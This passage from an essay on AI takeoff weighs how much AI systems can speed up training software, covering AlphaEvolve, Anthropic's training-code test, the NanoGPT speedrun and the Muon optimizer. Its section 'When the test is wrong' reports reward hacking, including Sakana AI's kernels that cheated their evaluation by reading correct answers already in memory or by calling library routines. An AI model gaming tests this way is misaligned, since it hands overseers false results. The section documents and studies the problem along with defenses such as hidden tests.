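Published figures for large runs are near this value. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and DeepSeek reported 39 to 44 percent for DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, depending on how it counted attention. Slides from the programming conference C++Now (2025) give 57.8 percent for PaLM, a 2022 language model trained on 6,144 of Google's chips, but that includes calculations the chips repeated to save memory. Google's figure without them was 46.2 percent, which puts the ceiling at 2.2x.

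Ho guesses that AI software improves 10x a year. At that rate, the 2.5x gain from perfect kernels equals less than five months of progress, and at 3x a year it equals ten months. If Wentworth's several orders of magnitude mean a factor of 1,000, perfect kernels would leave a factor of 400 to find elsewhere, mostly in methods that learn more from the same amount of computation. AI systems that write faster kernels are useful to a laboratory, but faster kernels alone can't produce Wentworth's jump.

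The practical ceiling is probably lower, because thousands of chips have to exchange results and sometimes wait for one another, and some break down. Even if a whole training run matched the 73 percent that Intel's library achieved on one chip, it would be only 1.8 times as fast as at 40 percent.

Moving all the work from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would raise the ceiling from 2.5x to 5x, because an H100 can do twice as many operations a second in the shorter format. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, and a laboratory has to train a model with them to find out whether it learns as well. Kernels could also have more room for improvement when a finished model writes text. Chips tend to use less of their theoretical speed then, because they must repeatedly read the model from memory to produce a few tokens. However, memory speed limits how much of the unused speed engineers can recover.

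The calculation also assumes that all the arithmetic is necessary. A program can keep a chip fully busy with unnecessary arithmetic, and an algorithm that avoids it is not bound by the calculated limit.

### Algorithms improve in jumps

Suppose a shop has a list of its daily profits and losses and wants to find the run of consecutive days with the highest total. The simplest program adds up every possible run from scratch, so its work grows as n³, where n is the number of days. Reusing earlier sums reduces this to n², which is about a million times faster for a list of a million days. A later algorithm needs only one pass through the list, which makes it about another million times faster. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares this combined trillionfold gain with a roughly 30,000-fold improvement in hardware over 30 years.

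*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examines how typical such cases are, using algorithms for 113 problems collected from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It counts a new algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps in the worst case grows more slowly with the size of the problem. For just under half the problems, algorithms improved little or not at all. For 14 percent, they improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because an algorithm whose steps grew exponentially was replaced by one whose steps grew much more slowly.

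The gains were larger for larger problems:

| Size of problem (n) | Median improvement per year | Share of problems where algorithms improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Better algorithms for finding the closest match to an item in a collection gave a 15-fold gain with 100 items and about a four-million-fold gain with 100 million. Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have therefore been especially important in fields with large datasets, including machine learning.

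Their most important result for takeoff is that hardware improved fairly steadily, while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps. On average, each problem had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Leiserson and colleagues likewise expect future gains from software and computer design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

Sherry and Thompson show that computer scientists have fairly often replaced an algorithm whose running time grows too quickly, which is the kind of jump a reader suggested to Christiano in 2018. But many of the largest gains are measured from a crude first method that was too slow for large problems. For example, the first algorithm for finding the best arrangement of a search tree took exponential time. In 1971, one paper reduced this to n³ and another to roughly n times a slowly growing factor. These discoveries made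 large trees practical, but no industry had been running the exponential version on them.

Improvement has also slowed. Researchers found better algorithms for 34 percent of known problems in the 1970s, and for a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their mathematical limit, the easy discoveries were gone, or researchers had turned to approximate methods. Their survey excludes approximate methods, so it is an imperfect guide to neural networks, whose training has no single correct answer to reach. A theoretical gain may also be useless in practice. The matrix multiplication methods whose work grows most slowly with the size of the matrix are one published in 1990 and its successors. Their large overhead usually makes them impractical, and Sherry and Thompson know of no working program that uses any of them.

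A large speedup in one algorithm may also do little for a whole training run. If attention takes 20 percent of the run's time, an infinitely fast replacement would make the run only 1.25 times as fast. A sudden thousandfold speedup of the whole run would require a new algorithm for nearly everything the run does, or many separate discoveries at about the same time.

Chess shows how large gains can add up without a jump. Gwern, a writer who collects examples of order-of-magnitude speed-ups in software, cites an estimate that today's chess programs could have beaten the world champion on a 1994 desktop computer. IBM's Deep Blue beat him only in 1997, with specially built hardware. Yet AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of the best chess programs equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Programmers had left a great deal of speed unused in 1994, and they found it over decades.

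Limited hardware may be part of the reason. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but need better computers to explore most of them. On this account, growth in computing power determines how fast people discover better algorithms.

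## AI systems that search for faster algorithms

Wentworth expects the jump shortly after AI systems can develop and code numerical algorithms better than people. They already can for some small, well-defined problems. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved on the work of expert mathematicians and engineers, and Google has used it on the software that trains its Gemini models. The results on that software give an early indication of how much a leading laboratory had overlooked.

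Before AlphaEvolve, DeepMind had built more specialised systems. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps, and AlphaDev (2023) found slightly shorter routines for sorting a few numbers. A later system, FunSearch, used a language model to write code, but it could change only one short function at a time and needed millions of attempts. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of attempts.

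### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a repeated cycle of changes and tests. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database of earlier versions, plus a few others as examples.
2. It gives them to a language model, with their scores, and asks for an improvement.
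3. The model writes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the new version and measures how well it does.
5. The new version joins the database, where a good score makes it more likely to serve as a starting point later.

The scoring program rejects useless suggestions with little computing by running easy tests first. Only promising suggestions go on to harder tests, which can take about 100 hours of computing for a single program. The 2025 version used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally produced better ones.

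Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when they used only a small language model, and when the model started from the original program every time instead of building on earlier improvements. Better language models should therefore make the search more productive. But the method works only on problems that a computer can score, which rules out anything that needs experiments by hand.

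### Records in mathematics

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that needs only 49. AlphaTensor reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers, which combine an ordinary number with a multiple of the square root of −1. Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first improvement for complex numbers in 56 years.

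The saving is about 2 percent, but it grows for larger matrices, because a program can split them into a four-by-four grid of blocks and apply the method again inside each block. A matrix with 4,096 rows allows six rounds of splitting, so Strassen's method needs (49 ÷ 48)^6 = 1.13 times as many multiplications as the new one. The discovery is of little use for training AI, because neural networks calculate with ordinary numbers, and each of the new method's complex multiplications takes at least three ordinary ones.

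AlphaEvolve also beat the records for 13 other sizes of matrix, using 1.3 to 4.5 percent fewer multiplications. On more than 50 open problems elsewhere in mathematics, it matched the best known solution for about 75 percent and beat it for about 20 percent. For example, it raised the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Many of the solutions it only matched are probably the best possible.

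### Google's own software

Google tried AlphaEvolve on the program that assigns jobs to the computers in its data centres. A computer can run out of memory while half of its processing power is still free, and that half then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for choosing a computer. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a computer's free processing power and a fraction *m* of its free memory, that computer's score is

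−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The formula favours computers that have plenty of processing power and memory free, in the proportion the job needs. If the job would take 40 percent of a computer's free processing power and 40 percent of its free memory, that computer scores −2.8. If it would take 20 percent of the free processing power and 80 percent of the free memory on a second computer, that one scores −5.25, so the job goes to the first. Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

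Any competent engineer could have written this formula, and Google could easily measure its effect, yet nobody there had found it. It is the kind of overlooked improvement that Wentworth describes. It is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is far too small to matter for takeoff.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. The kernel splits matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rules for choosing the size than with the engineers' rules, and this shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5 percent.

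The biggest improvement was to the FlashAttention kernel in a transformer that Google runs at large scale. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32 percent faster by editing low-level code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers seldom change by hand.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Improvement factor |
|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4×4 complex matrices | 1.02 |
| Matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini | 1.23 |
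| Gemini's whole training run | 1.01 |
| FlashAttention kernel in one model | 1.32 |
| Google's usable computing | 1.007 |
| Wentworth's forecast, if "several" orders of magnitude means three | 1,000 |

If AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, a 1 percent cut in training time equals about three days of ordinary progress. A thousandfold gain would take nearly 690 such cuts, far more than faster kernels could provide.

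Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve improved the Gemini kernel in days instead of several months of engineering, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks instead of months. With a search this fast, even minor kernels may be worth tuning for each new chip.

These results support Christiano's view that leading companies have already made most of the easy improvements to the software they spend most on. Google also had good reason to publish its best results, so the typical gain may be even smaller. But the models that AlphaEvolve used in 2025 were much weaker than today's, and Google asked it to improve existing parts rather than invent new ways of training. Most of Wentworth's gain would have to come from new ways of training.

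### Later systems and less crowded fields

Other developers soon built similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source ones, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced a fourth five months after Google announced AlphaEvolve. Using models that anyone can download, this system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. By March 2026, *Kernel-Smith* (2026) was applying the approach to kernels in SGLang and LMDeploy, two programs for running language models. Google had only a brief lead with its search method, as Christiano would expect of an idea that works.

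Google has also opened AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, with a private preview announced in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and general availability in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. In Google's Spanner database, AlphaEvolve cut the extra data written to storage by 20 percent.

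Klarna's doubling of speed is a far bigger gain than the 1 percent on Gemini. Klarna presumably has fewer kernel specialists than Google, so its code probably had more waste to remove. The comparison is loose, since both figures come from a company promoting its product. Still, it fits the idea that large gains remain mainly where few experts have looked.

AI systems have made even larger gains in algorithms for quantum computers, which store information in units called qubits. Engineers hope to use these machines to simulate molecules and nuclear fusion, but today's are far too small. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published cheaper algorithms that teams of AI agents, based on its Gemini 4 models, had found. CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs* lists the results:

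| Task | How many times cheaper or faster |
|---|---|
| Calculating an arcsine, a step in many quantum algorithms | 290 |
| Simulating a step in laser-driven fusion | 11.8 |
| Simulating a light-sensitive molecule | 8 |
| One version of Grover's search algorithm | 2.57 |
| Simulating an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 2.5 |

Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) explains that the resources needed here are usually measured by multiplying the number of error-protected qubits by the number of T gates, a demanding kind of operation. For the fusion simulation, the number of qubits fell from 5,650 to 4,338, a factor of 1.3, so the number of T gates must have fallen about ninefold to account for the rest of the reduction.

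Google gave each problem to several independent teams of agents. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that an idea could enter a shared notebook only after Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, had accepted a proof that it worked. Every four hours, agents from each team compared proposals. The researchers say their own knowledge of quantum algorithms also contributed to the results.

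The arcsine result, in which AI agents improved a widely used routine by about two and a half orders of magnitude, comes close to what Wentworth predicts. But no existing machine can run these circuits, so their inefficiency hasn't yet affected anyone, and Christiano expects large gains to remain available in neglected areas like this one. The gains were also much smaller for complete simulations than for the single routine. Google calculated all the figures itself, and Infobae found no mention of an independent evaluation.

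### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic asks every model it releases to make the same code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

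In eleven months, Anthropic's models went from slightly below this human result to 13 times above it. On this narrow task, AI systems apparently went from about human level to far better within months, which is one way Wentworth's jump could happen. But the human result reflects less than a day's work, and someone with several weeks might get well past 4x.

The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic warns that it therefore doesn't show Claude could make the company's real training runs 52 times as fast. A program that can become 52 times as fast must be spending at least 98 percent of its time on avoidable work or waiting.

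If the starting code uses 1 percent of a chip's theoretical speed and Claude raises this to 52 percent, the code runs 52 times faster. A laboratory whose code already uses 40 percent would get a speedup of only 1.3 times by reaching the same level. As with the slow Python program for multiplying matrices, a huge speedup may mostly reflect how poor the starting code was. Anthropic's test is good evidence of how quickly AI systems are improving at this work, but it is a poor way to estimate how much waste remains in a leading laboratory's software.

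### When the test is wrong

All these systems rely on automatic tests, and a search that tries thousands of programs may find a fault in the test before it finds a better program. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, named after CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over kernels in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks.

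Some of the kernels were bogus. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined them, and that the AI system had cheated the evaluation. Sakana AI apologised, tightened the test and promised to revise its paper, according to a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford lab Scaling Intelligence, which created a well-known set of kernel problems, explains how such cheating can work. One kind of kernel does nothing, but passes because the test reads its output from memory that already holds the correct answer. In other cases, the model writes a new kernel but never runs it and calls an existing library routine instead, so the program gives correct answers but contains no working improvement.

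Simple arithmetic can expose some of these errors. If the old kernel ran at 20 percent of the chip's theoretical maximum speed, a new one that does the same calculations can be at most five times as fast, so a measured gain of 100 times would mean that something was wrong with the test.

Researchers call this problem *reward hacking*. The system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. One safeguard is to hide some tests from the system. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses separate, hidden tasks to study thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up kernels and other algorithms. Google similarly let AlphaEvolve work on the Gemini kernel with half of the matrix shapes that its engineers commonly used, then tested the result on the other half.

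Google's checks of correctness varied with the problem:

| Result | How Google measured the gain | How Google checked correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication method | Counting multiplications | Exact algebra |
| Gemini kernel | Timing it on Google's chips | The change affected only how the kernel divided its work |
| Data-centre scheduling | A simulation, then measurements in real data centres | The formula only ranked computers already able to run the job |
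| FlashAttention kernel | Timing it | Random inputs, then a review by human experts |
| Quantum algorithms | Counting qubits and operations | Proofs checked by Lean |

Measuring speed was the easiest part of evaluation in every case where Google could run the program. Correctness was easy to check when a change couldn't affect the answer, but checking the FlashAttention kernel took expert work because random inputs can miss a rare error. Proofs avoid this problem, as long as someone has correctly stated what the program should do.

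### Code that passes but isn't good enough

Most software has no exact older version to compare against. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of AI programmers, therefore uses 500 real problems from open-source projects. The AI system gets the code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its change passes tests based on the project's own tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI argued that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI's reasons were contamination (models had seen some of the problems in training) and badly designed tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a search guided by such tests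 would discard good programs.

Tests can also accept bad changes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

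That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency. METR also showed them 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had accepted, and the reviewers approved only 68 percent. Even experts who know a project well disagree about what is good enough, which supports Wentworth's claim that people find quality hard to judge.

The reviewers complained about messy code, damage to other parts of the program and failures to fix the original problem. The Decoder points out that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. The share of acceptable changes seemed to grow 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but METR considers this evidence weak.

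METR doesn't conclude that the AI systems were incapable of better work. They had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, so later models may well do better.

Poor style matters less in a kernel than in a program that hundreds of people modify, but engineers still care about style. Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula over a neural network partly because its engineers could read the formula, predict its behaviour and correct any faults. It is even harder to establish that a new training method is useful, because no quick test covers everything people will use the finished model for.

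Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about AI research as a whole, because AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software and see which ones speed up their own progress. But somebody has to design the tests first. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a slower process, in which experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing the first results. A laboratory with similar difficulties could wait months for a useful scoring rule, even if its AI systems were ready to search overnight.

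## A public training contest and the new optimizers

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed target as fast as possible. The contest publishes the code behind every record, so anyone can see how many improvements were still possible in a piece of AI training software, how large each one was and how long people took to find it.

The contest began with a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In May 2024 his program reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The researcher Keller Jordan then started a race to beat that time.

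ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's page from early 2025, gives the rules. Contestants use the same eight chips and may change almost anything except the text the model reads. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 or less on a fixed set of other text. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and 3.28 means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Results vary by chance, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that luck would explain their average less than 1 percent of the time.

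By the end of January 2025, contestants had cut the time to just under 3 minutes. It stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times as fast as Karpathy's program. In June 2026 the company Recursive reported 77.5 seconds, 35 times as fast as Karpathy's program.

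### Five large steps and many small ones

The five largest improvements among the first 20 all came within six months.

| Date | Main change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | Better learning rate, newer way of encoding word positions | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43x |
| 4 October 2024 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26x |
| 14 October 2024 | Four changes to the model's design and starting values | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47x |
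| 6 November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, two smaller changes | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32x |
| 19 November 2024 | A new library for attention, longer texts | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43x |

Together these five made training 5.0 times as fast. The other 71 improvements up to March 2026 made it another 6.3 times as fast, averaging 2.6 percent each. The five large steps supplied 47 percent of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. Even the large steps were modest, and several combined multiple changes.

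The easy gains also dwindled. Training time halved about every two months until January 2025, and about every 13 months after that. The later improvements averaged only 1.3 percent each.

The training time fell fastest between 4 October and 19 November 2024, from 24.9 to 5.03 minutes. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that training at this scale, with the data and model size fixed, has become about 1.6 times as efficient each year since 2019. At that rate, the fivefold gain made in those six and a half weeks would have taken 3.4 years. No record in that period was credited to an AI system. The jump came soon after people started competing to speed up a program that few had tried to make faster.

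But much of this speedup came from applying ideas that were already known. A METR researcher, helped by an AI system, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing ideas made it 3.0 times as fast, and ideas that originated in the contest made it 1.6 times as fast. A leading laboratory would already have known most of the borrowed techniques. The factor of 1.6 is the best estimate here of the speedup that everybody had missed, although a laboratory may have known some of those ideas too and kept them secret.

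Most of the gain did not require brilliance either. METR rated each contribution by how hard it would have been to think of, and attributes a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup to shallow and moderate ones, such as moving to a new version of a standard library and halving one setting. The deeper ideas, which appeared throughout the contest, account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

Unlike the slow Python program for multiplying matrices, Karpathy's program already used its chips quite well. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that contestants mainly reduced the number of calculations, and that everything else, including better kernels, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. By early 2025 the model reached the target after training on 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. The ceiling on gains from better kernels doesn't limit how much contestants can save by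 reducing calculations.

### What a record costs

METR also estimated how much work the records took, by interviewing two of the most active contributors and separately asking an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, both methods gave about 16 hours per 1 percent of speedup. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup achieved by July 2026 took about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work by one person. METR considers the estimate very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed.

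Three Yale students had the same experience in 2026 when they tried a couple of dozen ideas (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). About a third failed after a single training run. The rest needed about eight runs each, because the loss varied by chance by about 0.0014 between runs, more than most of the improvements they were looking for.

Their one success changed about 15 lines of code. When a model processes a token, attention adds information from other tokens, but it also adds some information about the token itself, which the model already has. The students let the model learn how much of this repetition to remove. The model then needed 1,410 training steps instead of 1,440, and training time fell from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. djdumpling suggests this idea worked because it added something new, whereas a replacement for an existing part has to beat a version that others have tuned for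 months.

So when anyone can check a claim within minutes, people find the gains quickly, mostly in small steps, until each further step takes a lot of work. This is close to what Christiano expects. But a quick test doesn't catch everything. In early 2026 an AI system called Station found that one of the program's settings had no effect. Dozens of people had studied the code to save fractions of a second, and for months none had noticed. METR calls this finding one of the notable AI contributions to the contest.

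### AI agents as contestants

The speedrun is also a convenient test for AI agents, because researchers can compare them with people who worked on the same code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the early records into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code of one record and had to match the speed of the next. Some agents also got hints, ranging from an outline of the new code to a description like a research paper. Without hints, the agents recovered no more than 20 percent of the human speedups, and they struggled even with detailed hints. Because people had already published the answers, the tasks tested whether agents could reproduce improvements rather than discover them.

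Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official records credited an AI system together with a human contributor. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but notes that recent human records looked much the same. Nobody has said how much compute the systems used, how many attempts failed or how closely people guided them. METR adds that developers are more likely to report successes, so isolated records are weak evidence of how AI compares with human effort.

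To get a fairer comparison, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record. The Decoder reports real gains of about 1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be chance. METR estimates that people need $2,500 for each 1 percent, so they would have gained about 4 percent with the same $10,000. The best agents gained more per dollar than people only on budgets up to about $3,300, because they found a few small gains quickly and then got stuck.

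Specialised systems do somewhat better. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones and checks the results for cheating and luck. The system cut the training time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a reduction of 2.8 percent.

The other evidence comes from a newer version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and a few related settings. Contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

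The agents had relied heavily on human work. They were good at adjusting settings and combining methods people had published, and they needed new human records to keep improving. When the company required them to try only new ideas, none of those ideas beat the starting program.

In August 2026 Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training AI, published a larger test, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. In it, 18 models worked without internet access for up to nearly nine days. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim was 2,600 steps, which the contest had not yet accepted.

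| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human claim closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in the earlier experiment, where it could read other people's code. It also had more time and help then, but the difference suggests how much it relied on human ideas. Fable 5 recovered most of the human progress without looking anything up, although it may have learned some of the methods from its training data. None of the 18 models invented a fundamentally new method.

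According to Prime Intellect, almost every model thought of the same winning ideas, but the best models were better at running experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated doubtful tests and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. Weaker models therefore fell short largely because they tested ideas poorly, even though scoring was automatic and a training run took only minutes.

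The results are noisy, since two attempts by the same model could differ by 54 steps after a day. Fable 5 was far ahead of the second-best model, but weaker models had already found part of the gain, so the results don't look like a sudden switch from useless to superhuman.

### Adam and Muon

The contest's most important invention is Muon, an optimizer listed in the table of large steps. An optimizer is the part of a training program that determines how to change a model's parameters. After the model processes some text, the program calculates a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter against its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size. This works badly when some gradients are thousands of times larger than others.

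Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, corrects for the differences. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, *m* for the gradient and *v* for the gradient's square, and changes the parameter by

−(learning rate) × *m* ÷ √*v*.

If a parameter's gradient is always 0.001, then *m* and √*v* are both 0.001, and the parameter moves by the full learning rate. A parameter whose gradient is always 10 moves just as far. If the gradient keeps switching between 1 and −1, *m* is close to zero and the parameter hardly moves. Most language model developers adopted AdamW, a version that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

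Adam treats every parameter separately. But most parameters in a transformer belong to matrices that turn one list of numbers into another, and Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole. A small example shows why this can help. Suppose the average gradient of a matrix with two rows and two columns is

(5, 4)
(4, 5).

This gradient has two independent directions. One affects inputs whose two numbers are equal, such as (1, 1), and has a strength of 9. The other affects inputs whose numbers are opposite, such as (1, −1), and has a strength of 1. If the gradient stays the same for a while, Adam divides each entry by its own size and gets a matrix of four ones. Multiplying (1, −1) by that matrix gives zero, so the model learns nothing about the weaker direction. Muon sets both strengths to about 1, which gives

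(1, 0)
(0, 1),

and the model learns equally fast in both directions.

Calculating the strengths exactly would take too long for large matrices. Muon instead scales the matrix down and repeats a short series of matrix multiplications five times. Each round changes a direction's strength from *s* to

3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵.

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 0.5 ends at 0.77. These final values are only roughly equal, but Jordan and his colleagues found that the difference hardly affects training. According to ecosyste.ms, Muon adds less than 2 percent to the time per step in the contest, and the model learns as much from two-thirds of the text.

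Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested the repeated multiplication used in Muon in a theoretical paper, and Jordan had worked out many of the method's details in an earlier contest for training image classifiers. Jordan and Bernstein then applied the method to the speedrun.

For ten years, developers had usually trained language models with Adam or a close variant, on runs that eventually cost many millions of dollars. Anyone with eight chips could have tested an alternative. This is better evidence for Wentworth's view than Google's 1 percent saving on Gemini, because it concerns how the model learns and not just how fast the chips run. Still, if AI software improves threefold each year, a 1.5-fold gain equals less than five months of progress.

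### Whether the gains survive in larger models

Jordan doubts that all the speedrun's techniques will work on much larger models, especially the techniques that impose extra structure on the network, but an early test was encouraging. He scaled up the program of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, and matched that model's score on a test of common sense for $233. Karpathy's reproduction had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the records set that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's program, so most but not all of the gain carried over to the larger model.

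Karpathy has since used many ideas from the contest in nanochat, another of his teaching projects. In a January 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), he said nanochat could train a model better than the original GPT-2 in about three hours for $73. He put OpenAI's cost in 2019 at about $43,000. Cheaper chips and better data account for a good part of that 600-fold reduction.

Optimizers are harder to judge because their performance depends on settings such as the learning rate. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested such claims by comparing ten optimizers on models of four sizes, from 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text for its size, and they carefully tuned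 every optimizer's settings, including AdamW's.

In earlier comparisons, researchers had often tuned only the new optimizer, or given both optimizers the same settings even though their best settings differ. Suppose training takes 100 hours with AdamW at inherited settings, 70 hours with AdamW at its best settings and 65 hours with a new optimizer. A paper that uses the inherited settings reports a 1.54-fold speedup, but the speedup over well-tuned AdamW is only 1.08-fold. Some papers also compared optimizers in the middle of training. The optimizer that is ahead at that point can fall behind at the end, when the learning rate decreases.

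With fair tuning, Muon and similar optimizers that adjust whole matrices were still the fastest. But their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for those with 1.2 billion parameters. If that trend continued, the speedup would almost disappear at the size of a leading model.

Some laboratories nevertheless chose Muon for very large models, including two Chinese models that METR names, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, though it uses only a small fraction of them for any one token. So Muon can work at hundreds of times the scale of the comparison. The choice suggests that the developers expected a benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was. Even a 1.1-fold speedup, which is far too small to cause a jump in capability, would be reason enough to switch because it would save about $45 million on a $500 million training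 run.

Small tests can also reject methods that would work in longer runs, and checking a contest's records carefully doesn't prevent this. The Yale students tried four other optimizers that adjust to the training data slowly. One, AdEMAMix, averages gradients over tens of thousands of steps, while the contest's run lasts about 1,500. All four failed, and djdumpling thinks they might have done better in the contest for a larger model.

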